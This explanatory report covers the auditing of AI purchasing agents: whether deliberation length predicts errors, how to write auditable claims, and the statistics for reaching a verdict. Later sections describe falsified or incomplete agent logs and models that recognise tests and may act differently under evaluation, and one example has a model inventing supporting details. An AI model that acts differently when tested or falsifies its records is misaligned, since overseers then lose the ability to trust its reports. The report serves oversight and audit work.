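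But the company can't conclude from the upper rows that a longer minimum time would help. A run may be short because a supplier's page failed to load and the agent had to choose without it. Long runs would then be more accurate because the agent had more information, and a longer minimum time wouldn't make the page load. To answer the third question, the company would need an experiment that varies the amount of deliberation.

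### Why a slow answer can mean care or difficulty

Psychologists have studied the same ambiguity in people. They often model a decision between two answers as a gradual accumulation of noisy evidence, which ends when the total reaches a boundary for one answer or the other. Let *v* be the average speed at which evidence builds up in favour of the correct answer, and *a* the distance from the starting point to each boundary. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 per unit of time, the model gives

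probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−2*av*))

average time = (*a*/*v*) tanh(*av*)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, a function that rises from 0 towards 1. A harder problem has a lower *v*, while a more careful person sets a higher *a*:

| | *v* | *a* | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Harder problem | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| More careful person | 1 | 1.5 | 95% | 1.36 |

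People take longer to decide when a choice is harder, which makes errors more common, or when they are being more careful, which makes errors rarer. Someone who knows only how long a decision took can't tell which of these caused the delay. A language model may not decide by accumulating evidence as a person does, but an auditor who has only the lengths of its runs faces the same problem.

### Harder problems usually take longer

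An earlier study of seven kinds of reasoning task reported that reasoning models use more tokens on problems that take people longer. Arthur tested this on 160 very short stories. Each item gives the beginning and end of a story, and the task is to choose the more plausible of two explanations for what happened in between. The 120 human participants each answered 40 items and were correct 78.8% of the time.

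Longer items took people longer to read (a correlation of 0.67), so Arthur removed the effect of length before comparing human times with token counts. The correlations then ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 for the seven reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3, which has no separate reasoning stage, had the weakest at 0.20. For GPT-OSS-20B, the correlation rose from 0.41 with one run per item to 0.55 when token counts were averaged over 25 runs at a higher temperature. Token counts from GPT-OSS-120B, the closest match, accounted for only about 30% of the variation in human times.

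People and models also struggled with the same stories. On average, 48.7% of people got an item right when at least three quarters of the models got it wrong, compared with 84.6% when at least three quarters of the models got it right. Token counts are therefore a reasonable but imprecise sign of difficulty.

*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models of different sizes and from different developers on 30 medical benchmarks, and found that the models typically used more tokens for wrong answers. This could happen even if length itself does no harm, because hard problems may produce both longer answers and more mistakes.

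GPT-OSS models used more tokens when they were wrong, but the study also contains evidence that the extra tokens did not cause the errors. These models have low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort, and higher settings improved results on almost every benchmark. Warner and colleagues think it more likely that hard questions lead to long reasoning than that long reasoning leads to mistakes.

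In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) interpret a similar pattern less favourably. They tested models on stories about what people believe, including what one person thinks another believes about a third. On HiToM, their most difficult benchmark, DeepSeek-R1's errors clustered among responses 8,000 to 10,000 characters long. The longest wrong answers mostly came from questions with several layers of belief, so difficulty explains at least part of the pattern.

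A token limit may also explain some of the errors in that cluster. Gong and colleagues capped responses at 2,048 tokens wherever the model allowed it, which is roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English, so the cap may have cut off some answers.

Barazandeh and colleagues found that difficulty also slows models down when they choose an action with known payoffs. Their models received noisy measurements of a simulated laboratory sample and had to accept or reject it. Accepting a good sample earned 1 point, accepting a bad one lost 1 point, and rejecting a sample earned nothing and carried a tiny penalty for removing it. The researchers called a decision easy if two simple rules based on the measured quality both gave the best action, and hard if neither did.

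The median response time rose from 2.8 seconds on easy decisions to 7.8 seconds on hard ones for Claude Opus 5.5, and from 1.3 to 10.2 seconds for Claude Fable 5.1. On the hard decisions, Opus chose the best action 88% of the time and Fable 60%. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, running without reasoning, still answered hard decisions in about a second but were right only 17% to 28% of the time. A slow response was a sign of a difficult decision, but the two slower models were right far more often on those decisions. These are different models, so the comparison doesn't show that extra time caused all of the difference.

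### Longer attempts at the same problem

Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared correct and wrong attempts at the same problems, using published data from people and six open-weight reasoning models. The main test, H-ARC, has 400 visual puzzles where the solver must work out a rule for transforming a grid of coloured squares. The models' reasoning tended to be longer on puzzles that took people longer, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.30 for five of the models.

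Wang then gave each problem its own baseline. If *t* is the length of an attempt and *c* is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the basic model is

log *t* = *γ*(problem) + *βc* + error

The baseline *γ* absorbs whatever makes a problem take longer for everyone, and *β* measures how much longer correct attempts were than wrong attempts at the same problem. Converted into percentages, the estimates for the three tasks are:

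| Task | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles (H-ARC) | +27% | −21% |
| Intuitive physical and social reasoning (INTUIT) | +11% | −28% |
| Reasoning about relations (Cortes) | +52% | +36% |

On the visual puzzles, people's correct attempts were longer than their wrong ones, whereas the models' correct attempts were shorter. INTUIT shows the same contrast, although the difference for people isn't statistically significant. On Cortes, correct attempts were longer for both people and models. A model's wrong attempts are therefore not consistently longer than its correct ones, even after controlling for the problem.

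The Cortes result also depends heavily on how the analysis measures difficulty. Each model made only five to eight errors on this task. When Wang estimated a single set of baselines for people and models together, the models' *β* changed from +0.31 to −0.50. Human attempts far outnumbered the models' attempts, so they largely determined the shared baselines. An auditor should estimate difficulty from the agent's own runs, because problems hard for people may not be equally hard for the agent.

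Another limitation in all three tasks is that the data contain only one attempt per model at each problem, so the figures for models compare different models on the same problem. If a puzzle is easy for DeepSeek-R1 and hard for GPT-OSS-120B, the baseline doesn't remove that difference. To learn whether one agent's long runs are worse than its short runs, an auditor has to run that agent repeatedly on each problem.

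The human records suggest why people and models might differ. Among failed attempts at the visual puzzles, the median number of grid edits was 16 in the fastest quarter and 79 in the slowest. Some people apparently gave up early, while others worked hard and still failed. Wang proposes that a solver continues as long as the expected improvement from more work justifies the effort, the same rule that determined when to make another look-up. A person may decide that a puzzle isn't worth more effort, while a model may have learned in training to keep producing text. The data are compatible with this explanation but don't test it.

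The wording of an attempt may help predict error beyond what its length does. At equal length, wrong model attempts at the visual puzzles contained about 0.43 more expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "hmm", per 1,000 characters than correct ones. On Cortes, wrong attempts contained more repeated phrases. An auditor could use either feature to choose runs for closer inspection, but the difference in expressions of doubt is small.

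Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, make a stronger claim about the reasoning text. They gave agents a version of the marshmallow test, in which children can eat one sweet now or wait and get two. At each of 20 steps, an agent could claim a small reward or wait for a larger one. Agents claimed early in about 17% of 84,540 runs across eight models. The researchers counted words such as "because", "if" and "but" in the last piece of reasoning before an early claim, and checked whether it contained arguments for both waiting and claiming.

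They found such contradictions in 0.43% of texts in the quarter with the fewest reasoning words per 100 words, and in 1.89% of texts in the quarter with the most. They conclude that more reasoning goes with more inconsistency, and warn against treating elaborate reasoning as a sign of reliability. But the rank correlation was only 0.04, which is too weak to help judge a single run.

The measure also can't show whether longer texts contain more contradictions, because it records how densely reasoning words occur. A sentence such as "it would be better to wait, but I'll eat it now" contains a reasoning word and would also count as a contradiction, so the two measures are partly linked by construction. The analysis covers only runs in which the agent claimed early, so it can't show whether reasoning words predict an early claim.

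### Making the model deliberate longer

The clearest evidence that deliberation can improve a choice comes from the laboratory decisions. Barazandeh and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 5.5 the same 1,200 decisions with reasoning off and at three levels of effort, so differences in difficulty can't explain the results. In this test the model could also choose to keep measuring or adjusting the sample, although there was never enough time left to do so.

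Average regret was 0.268 without reasoning and 0.057 at low effort, a drop of about 79%. Most of the regret without reasoning (0.189) came from continuing when the model should have accepted the sample, and reasoning reduced this part to 0.043. Much of the benefit therefore came from using the schedule to work out that there was no time left.

Medium and high effort produced no further detectable improvement. High effort raised the average cost per decision from $0.00055 to $0.00075, and the slowest 1% of responses took at least 14.2 seconds instead of 8.6. Claude Sonnet 5.5's regret was already low without reasoning (0.062), and adding reasoning made no detectable difference (0.047).

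Arthur ran GPT-OSS-20B on the 160 stories at low and high effort. Overall accuracy rose only from 82.5% to 86.3%. But on the third of the stories that people found hardest, it rose from 53.8% to 69.2%, while the easiest third showed no gain. An average that includes many easy problems can therefore hide a large benefit on difficult ones.

Extra deliberation improved accuracy much less when the model lacked the facts it needed. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) asked 14 models factual questions without access to search. They made the models reason for longer, either by changing their settings or by inserting the word "Wait" when they were about to stop. Most models became no more accurate. The accuracy of o4-mini hardly changed even though its reasoning became more than eight times as long.

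Some models gave more wrong answers when they reasoned for longer, mainly because they declined to answer less often. On one set of questions, GPT-OSS-20B's share of wrong answers rose by 25 percentage points between low and high reasoning effort. It had declined to answer 95% of the newly wrong questions at low effort. In one example, the model's reasoning first suggested that an event had happened "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details and later expressed fairly high confidence in that date.

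Zhao and colleagues explain the lack of improvement with an argument from information theory. If a fact can't be worked out from the question, reasoning can use only what the model already contains, and so can't add information about the right answer. Similarly, an agent that hasn't looked up a supplier's warranty and has no other evidence about it can't work out by thinking whether the warranty is long or short. Thinking can help only if it leads the agent to look up the warranty, or to recognize that the choice doesn't depend on it.

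In two other experiments, more deliberation seemed to do harm. On HiToM, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 fell from 83.8% at the lowest effort to 69.3% at the highest. The token limit may have contributed, since longer reasoning leaves less room for an answer. On the team's two easier benchmarks, effort made almost no difference. In the marshmallow experiment, agents that had to question themselves before each decision, without receiving any new information, were slightly more likely to claim early at any given step (odds ratio 1.10).

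### When a better answer arrives too late

More deliberation may also do more harm than good if the decision can't wait. In a separate test, Barazandeh and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 5.5 another 1,200 samples to accept or reject, once with reasoning and once without, in random order. They then calculated what would have happened if the laboratory had rejected every sample that got no answer within 2.1 seconds.

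Only 45% of the answers with reasoning arrived in time. Those answers were worth 0.051 points more than rejection on average, while the late ones would have been worth 0.251 more. Multiplying the share of answers that arrived on time by the average value of all answers gives an expected gain of 0.4525 × 0.1605 = 0.073 points per decision. The actual gain was only 0.4525 × 0.0509 = 0.023, because the answers that missed the deadline were worth more on average. Without reasoning, the model gained about 0.048 points per decision. When the researchers repeated the test with 300 new samples, late answers were again more valuable, but reasoning no longer did worse overall.

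In this experiment, the most valuable answers came with the longest deliberation, though studies of wrong answers might suggest the opposite. An answer's value is the number of points it gains over rejecting the sample. Responses with more than 400 reasoning tokens averaged 0.526 points, compared with 0.049 for reasoning-mode responses that used none. A correct rejection is worth zero however difficult it was, so these averages measure how many points would be lost by rejecting the sample instead, not how often the responses were correct.

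A purchasing agent faces a similar trade-off if a supplier's quote can expire. Suppose longer deliberation improves the choice by $20 on average but adds a 10% chance of losing a quote that would have saved $300. The expected loss of $30 is greater than the $20 gain. An auditor should therefore record both how long the agent took and what happens by default when it is late.

### From answering questions to choosing among options

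The laboratory experiment most resembles a purchasing decision of these studies, because each action had a known value and the researchers could calculate regret. The marshmallow test also involves a choice of action, but the agents already knew both rewards, so it mostly tests whether they stick to waiting. Arthur's participants and models chose between two explanations, one of which was correct, with all the evidence in front of them.

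The other studies mainly involve answering questions or solving puzzles. Many of the questions in *Medmarks* and in Gong and colleagues' benchmarks are multiple-choice, but the options are candidate answers, without attributes such as price and delivery time for the model to trade off. None of the experiments described here relates deliberation time to error when an agent looks up attributes and compares options.

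The problem of pooling also applies to purchasing, since it arises whenever difficulty affects both time and accuracy. The benefits of extra reasoning apply only in part, because a purchasing agent has to obtain information as well as use it, and in the button game described earlier, longer reasoning helped much more with using information than with obtaining it. For attempts at the same problem, the direction of the link between reasoning length and error differed among Wang's three tasks, so it can't be generalized to purchasing.

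Choices also differ from factual questions in that a wrong choice can be slightly or badly wrong. Two suppliers with weighted totals of 6.9 and 6.8 are hard to tell apart, so an agent may deliberate for a long time and still pick the worse one, but the regret is only 0.1. If the agent instead misreads a price and quickly picks a supplier that scores 4.0, the regret is 2.9. Long runs could therefore contain more of the errors but less of the total regret, so an auditor should analyze both errors and regret.

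### A test for a particular agent

Because published results differ so much, an auditor who wants to use deliberation time should test it on the agent being audited. A reasonable start is 40 purchasing problems with 20 runs each. The problems should vary in difficulty, and the agent should get most of them right in some runs and wrong in others, because the test compares correct and wrong runs of the same problem. The auditor should mix the problems in random order, so that server load doesn't coincide with difficulty, and mark runs that reached a limit.

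Next comes a logistic regression, which relates the odds of an error to deliberation time. If *p* is the probability of an error and *t* is the number of reasoning tokens in a run, the equation is

log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *α*(problem) + *β* log₂ *t*

Each problem has its own *α*, which represents its difficulty for this agent. The coefficient *β* measures how the odds of an error change when deliberation doubles. If *β* is 0.3, each doubling multiplies the odds by e^0.3, or about 1.35. On a problem with a 20% error rate, one doubling raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.34 and the error rate to about 25%.

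For the example with 200 runs, an auditor can replace log₂ *t* with a variable that is 1 for long runs and 0 for short ones, and treat the easy and hard groups as two problems. Without problem effects, the odds of an error are 2.8 times as high in long runs as in short ones. With problem effects, they are 0.62 times as high, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.26 to 1.5, so 200 runs are too few to show that long runs have fewer errors. The pooled coefficient has the wrong sign but would still be statistically significant.

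The ordinary method of fitting this equation exaggerates *β* when there are few runs per problem, and doubles the estimate when there are only two. A variant called conditional logistic regression avoids this by comparing runs only with other runs on the same problem. The auditor should also check whether *β* differs between easy and hard problems, since longer deliberation could help on one kind and hurt on the other, and a single coefficient would average the two effects.

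A reliable *β* doesn't guarantee useful predictions. To test the predictions, the auditor fits the model on some of the problems and predicts errors on the others. Holding back only individual runs isn't enough, because the model would already have an estimate of each problem's difficulty from the remaining runs. A new problem has no estimated *α*, so the prediction has to use information available at the time, such as the number of suppliers, how close the leading totals are and how many tokens the agent used.

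A common measure of such predictions is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong run receives a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct run, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every wrong run ranks above every correct one. For the 200 runs, the values are:

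| Basis of the risk score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Long runs rated riskier, all problems | 0.62 |
| Long runs rated riskier, easy problems only | 0.45 |
| Long runs rated riskier, hard problems only | 0.47 |
| Hard problems rated riskier | 0.75 |
| Difficulty and length together | 0.77 |

When all the problems are pooled, deliberation length seems to predict error only because it correlates with difficulty. An auditor who already knows a problem's difficulty can predict error very little better by also considering deliberation length.

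Even an AUROC above 0.5 may not support a practical alarm. In the example, flagging every long run catches 67% of the wrong runs but also flags 42% of the correct ones. If the same rates applied to an agent that was wrong only 5% of the time, one flagged run in 13 would be wrong.

The last comparison is between time and the inspection log itself. For each run, the auditor can determine whether the agent had sufficient information when it chose, then test whether time improves the predictions any further. In this invented example with 1,000 runs, it doesn't:

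| Information when the agent chose | Errors in short runs | Errors in long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 40 of 400 (10%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Insufficient | 50 of 100 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |
| All runs | 90 of 500 (18%) | 210 of 500 (42%) |

Deliberation time alone predicts errors with an AUROC of 0.64. Whether the agent had sufficient information predicts them with an AUROC of 0.74, which stays the same when time is added. The auditor could therefore ignore time and review the runs in which the agent chose with insufficient information. If time still predicted errors among runs with sufficient information, it might be a sign that the agent had trouble using the information, for example in comparing prices in different currencies.

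This result wouldn't prove that deliberation has no effect. More thinking might lead an agent to make more look-ups, which would give it sufficient information and prevent mistakes. A regression that controls for sufficiency leaves out that part of the effect. To measure the whole effect, the auditor should randomly assign runs of the same problems to different reasoning settings, as Wang proposes for future research, and compare errors and regret.

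Such an experiment needs many runs if the difference is small. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in accuracy from 80% to 85%, an auditor needs about 900 independent runs at each setting. Comparing settings on the same problems can reduce this number, but repeated runs on a few problems give little evidence of how the agent would do on others. If accuracy stops rising at some setting while the token count continues to grow, the company can choose that setting and avoid paying for the extra tokens.

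## Turning logs into an audit verdict

After scoring an agent's runs, an auditor has to tell the company whether a statement about the agent is true. The auditor can't use logs to verify "the agent researches its purchases carefully", because it's unclear what counts as careful research and which purchases the statement covers. "In fewer than 5% of purchases, the agent chooses without sufficient information" is much better, but people could still disagree about which version of the agent and which purchases it covers, and what evidence is needed.

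### Writing a claim that logs can settle

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, calls a claim auditable when it specifies a policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, and a decision rule. The auditor must be able to obtain the records and know who writes each one. The idea comes from assurance work, where accountants check that the criteria are suitable and the evidence is available before accepting a job. The company and the auditor should agree on all of this before anyone reads a log, because someone who already knows the results can choose a cutoff that gives the answer they want.

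For the supplier agent, the claim might look like this:

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy | Purchasing rules, version 2: when the agent chooses, no possible values of the unread cells would make another supplier better, given the company's weights and scores from 0 to 10 |
| Actions and period | A random sample of 200 different purchasing tasks from August, one run each, with model version M-2026-09-01 and the company's current prompt and tools |
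| Records and writers | Tool calls and results (a gateway run by the IT department); orders (the ordering system); suppliers and attributes available for each task (the purchasing department) |
| Decision rule | Supported if the 95% Wilson interval for the failure rate lies entirely below 5%, contradicted if it lies entirely above 5%, otherwise undecidable |

A company that finds this policy too strict could instead set a maximum expected regret. Either way, the policy has to include the weights.

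The three verdicts come from Zhao, but the rule in the last row does not. Zhao defines the verdicts for claims that every action meets a policy. One proven violation contradicts such a claim. To support it, the auditor needs evidence that the records captured every action and that each action met the policy. In all other cases the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. Zhao does not cover sampling, so a claim about a rate needs a separate statistical rule.

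Zhao illustrates the verdicts with invented records of an agent that emails documents. The firm says "a person approves every external email". The auditable version of this claim is that, for every external email with an attachment in March, a person gave prior approval on an authorization server, naming the recipient and the attachment. One email has only a confirmation in the agent's chat window. If the server's log is complete, the missing approval contradicts the claim for the whole month. For another email, the firm lost the server's log for that hour, so no one can tell whether an approval existed, and the verdict on that email is undecidable.

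An auditor of purchases faces the same problem as with the lost log, because choosing without sufficient information also means that something is missing, namely look-ups the agent didn't make. If the log contains no look-up of supplier A's delivery time, the auditor can count this against the agent only if the log would have recorded one. The auditor therefore needs a complete log to contradict the claim as well as to support it.

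### An intact log can still be incomplete

Companies often offer signed or tamper-evident logs as proof of what an agent did. In a hash chain, for example, each entry includes a short code calculated from the previous entry, so changing an entry later breaks the chain. This protects the integrity of the recorded entries but doesn't make the log complete, because an event that was never logged leaves the chain unbroken. The log's owner could also rebuild the entire chain undetected unless an outside party holds a copy of an earlier code.

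Zhao proves that an agent's own log cannot support some claims, however well the log is protected. One example is the claim that the agent checked the safety certificate before every purchase. Suppose the log shows three purchases, each preceded by a check. The agent may have made only those three, or it may also have made a fourth, unlogged purchase without checking. The auditor reads the same log in both cases, but the claim is true only in the first, so a decision rule that never gives a wrong verdict has to return "undecidable".

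The argument applies whenever the agent could have broken the policy without changing any independent record. Signing the logs doesn't help, because both logs would pass verification. If a policy requires a person to approve each purchase and its amount, no rule can support the claim that the agent complied unless an independent record shows those approvals with the amounts. Even an independent record may not be enough, for instance if the agent can buy through a channel that the record doesn't cover.

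The proofs assume that the company and its agent may leave actions out of the log but never invent them. That assumption is risky for an inspection log. Invented look-ups make the agent seem better informed than it was, and missing ones do the opposite, so a company that wants a favorable verdict has more reason to add look-ups than to remove them. An auditor has to check for invented look-ups as well as missing ones.

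### A second record at the tool interface

An agent's log usually comes from its harness, the software that runs the model and carries out its tool calls. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that in every one, only the harness wrote the log. They then added a hash chain to one harness and made it omit the model's reply from the log in 14 runs and record an invented sentence in another 14. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

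Records can also have gaps when no one intends to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, rejects any reply that contains several tool calls and records neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, its logs lacked tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. If a purchasing agent asked for all four prices at once under such a harness, the log would not show the request. Of 365 unaltered records from SWE-agent and other harnesses, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

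Careful reading did not reliably reveal false records. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records and asked models and people whether each record was genuine. Claude Sonnet 5 identified 49% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Panels of three people identified 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

Comparing the log with a second record worked much better. The researchers kept a separate ledger, outside the harness, that recorded the harness's exchanges with the model and its actions in the environment. An entry that appears only in the ledger points to an omission from the log, and one that appears only in the log points to an invention. On runs with GPT-5.5, using rules fixed in advance, this comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 unaltered records.

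For the supplier agent, the log from a gateway between the harness and the supplier database can serve as the second record if the team responsible for the agent can't edit it. But this log shows only what the database returned. The harness might shorten a long result before passing it to the model, so the auditor also needs a record of what reached the model. Neither record would include a price that the agent found through an unmonitored web browser.

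The EU AI Act does not currently require records this detailed. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic logging of events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to monitoring after release, and to monitoring by the organizations that use them. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), these duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I. Article 12 does not mention individual look-ups. Its closest requirement is for remote biometric identification, where logs must record the reference database and the input data that led to a match.

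### Twelve failures in 200 runs

Suppose the records are complete and the agent chose without sufficient information in 12 of the 200 runs. The observed failure rate is 6%, but this doesn't contradict the claim, because an agent with a true rate of 4% would fail 12 or more times in about 11% of such tests. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of runs and *z* = 1.96, the 95% Wilson interval is

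[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 12 failures in 200 runs, the confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3.5% to 10.2%. The claimed limit of 5% lies inside this interval, so the verdict is "undecidable". With 200 runs, three or fewer failures would support the claim, and 17 or more would contradict it.

Two hundred runs may therefore be too few even for a good agent. An agent with a true failure rate of 3% has only about a 15% chance of three or fewer failures in 200 runs. The auditor would need roughly 800 runs to have an 80% chance of supporting the claim for this agent. The auditor has to set that number in advance too, because adding runs until the interval falls below 5% will support false claims more often than the 95% level implies.

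The more familiar 95% interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian alternative for small tests because the familiar interval is often too narrow. In their simulations with 100 questions, it contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. When the test records no failures, it shrinks to a single point at 0%, as if the auditor were certain that the agent never fails.

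Suppose the agent has no failures in 60 runs. An agent with a true failure rate of 5% would have a 0.95⁶⁰ = 4.6% chance of the same result, so a rate of about 5% is still just plausible. The Wilson interval extends to 6.0%, which makes the claim that the rate is below 5% undecidable. A one-sided 95% limit, which allows only for the runs making the agent look better than it is, is 4.9% and would support the claim. An auditor who chose the method after seeing the runs could therefore reach either verdict. Under the Wilson rule, the agent would need 73 runs without a failure to support the claim.

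Missing records can also make a verdict "undecidable". If 200 runs include three known failures and five runs whose gateway records are lost, the true number of failures could be from three to eight. Three failures would support the claim, but eight would not. The auditor should report the reason for each undecidable verdict, because the remedy depends on it. Here the company needs to recover the lost records, whereas with 12 failures in 200 complete runs it needs a larger test.

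### Repeated runs of one task

The calculation above assumes 200 independent runs, but runs of the same task are usually not independent. An agent that reads too little for one purchase will probably do so again if the task is repeated. If all ten runs of a task always had the same outcome, they would give no more information about other tasks than a single run.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. It is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between tasks. A value of 0 means that runs of the same task are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and a value of 1 means that they always have the same outcome. With *T* runs per task, the statistician Leslie Kish's design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language models, is

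1 + ρ(*T* − 1)

Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the approximate number of independent runs they are worth. If ρ is 0.5 and the agent fails in 12 of 200 runs, the results are:

| Tasks | Runs per task | Equivalent independent runs | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 3.5% to 10.2% |
| 50 | 4 | 80 | 2.5% to 13.5% |
| 20 | 10 | 36 | 1.7% to 18.7% |

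A ρ of 0.5 is realistic for agents. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran two search agents 64 times on each question in GAIA, a set of tasks that require reasoning and tools, and found values from 0.30 to 0.77. Those values are for whether the answers were correct, so an auditor should run a pilot test to estimate ρ for insufficient information.

For a fixed total number of runs, they recommend covering as many tasks as possible. If the variance between tasks is five times the variance between runs, 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 runs each. The tests of order and deliberation time described earlier still require repeated runs.

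Different tasks can also be related. Fifty orders for the same part from the same four suppliers are closer to one task than to fifty. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which treat each group of related questions as a unit, because ignoring the groups can make confidence intervals too narrow. *GYROval* notes that this correction tends to understate uncertainty with fewer than about 50 groups.

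How much repetition helps also depends on whether the claim concerns the tested tasks or purchases in general. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, calls accuracy in the first case benchmark accuracy and in the second generalized accuracy. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows that enough repeated runs can make the uncertainty about the tested tasks as small as the auditor likes. Repeated runs can't remove the uncertainty about tasks outside the test.

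### From the test to ordinary purchases

More runs also don't correct a test with the wrong mix of tasks. Suppose an agent chooses without enough information in 2% of routine purchases and 20% of complex ones. If 10% of the test tasks are complex, its failure rate in the test is 3.8%, and a large enough test would support the claim. If 30% of the company's actual purchases are complex, the real rate is 7.4% and the claim is false. Reporting a separate rate for each kind of purchase would let the company recalculate the overall rate when its mix changes.

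A verdict also applies only to the agent the auditor tested, including its prompt, harness and tools. A new model version or a different look-up tool could change what the agent reads. To check that a deployed agent is the documented one, Zhao would compare the identifiers in its run records with the documented versions of the model, tools and controls. If they don't match, the old verdict no longer applies. A short retest may reveal a large change in the agent's look-ups, but 20 or 30 runs are too few to re-establish a failure rate below 5%.

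The agent may also behave differently because it recognizes the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to judge whether transcripts came from evaluations or real use. Their AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. The benchmark doesn't measure whether models think about being tested without being asked, or whether they change their behavior.

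The evidence on whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes one experiment in which researchers trained a model to act differently when it recognized a test, and another in which reasoning models' remarks that they were being tested had little effect on their behavior. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model under evaluation seemed to recognize the test.

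A purchasing agent that recognizes an audit might read more than usual, and the invented supplier names suggested earlier could reveal the test. To check for this, the auditor can compare the gateway's records of test runs with its records of similar ordinary purchases. If the agent reads an average of 12 cells in the test and only 7 in ordinary work, the test probably understates the agent's failure rate.

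The auditor can avoid the problem by applying the claim to a random sample of ordinary purchases. The auditor doesn't need the true values of the unread cells, but the company has to save the list of suppliers and attributes available at each purchase. Otherwise, the auditor won't know which cells the agent left unread.
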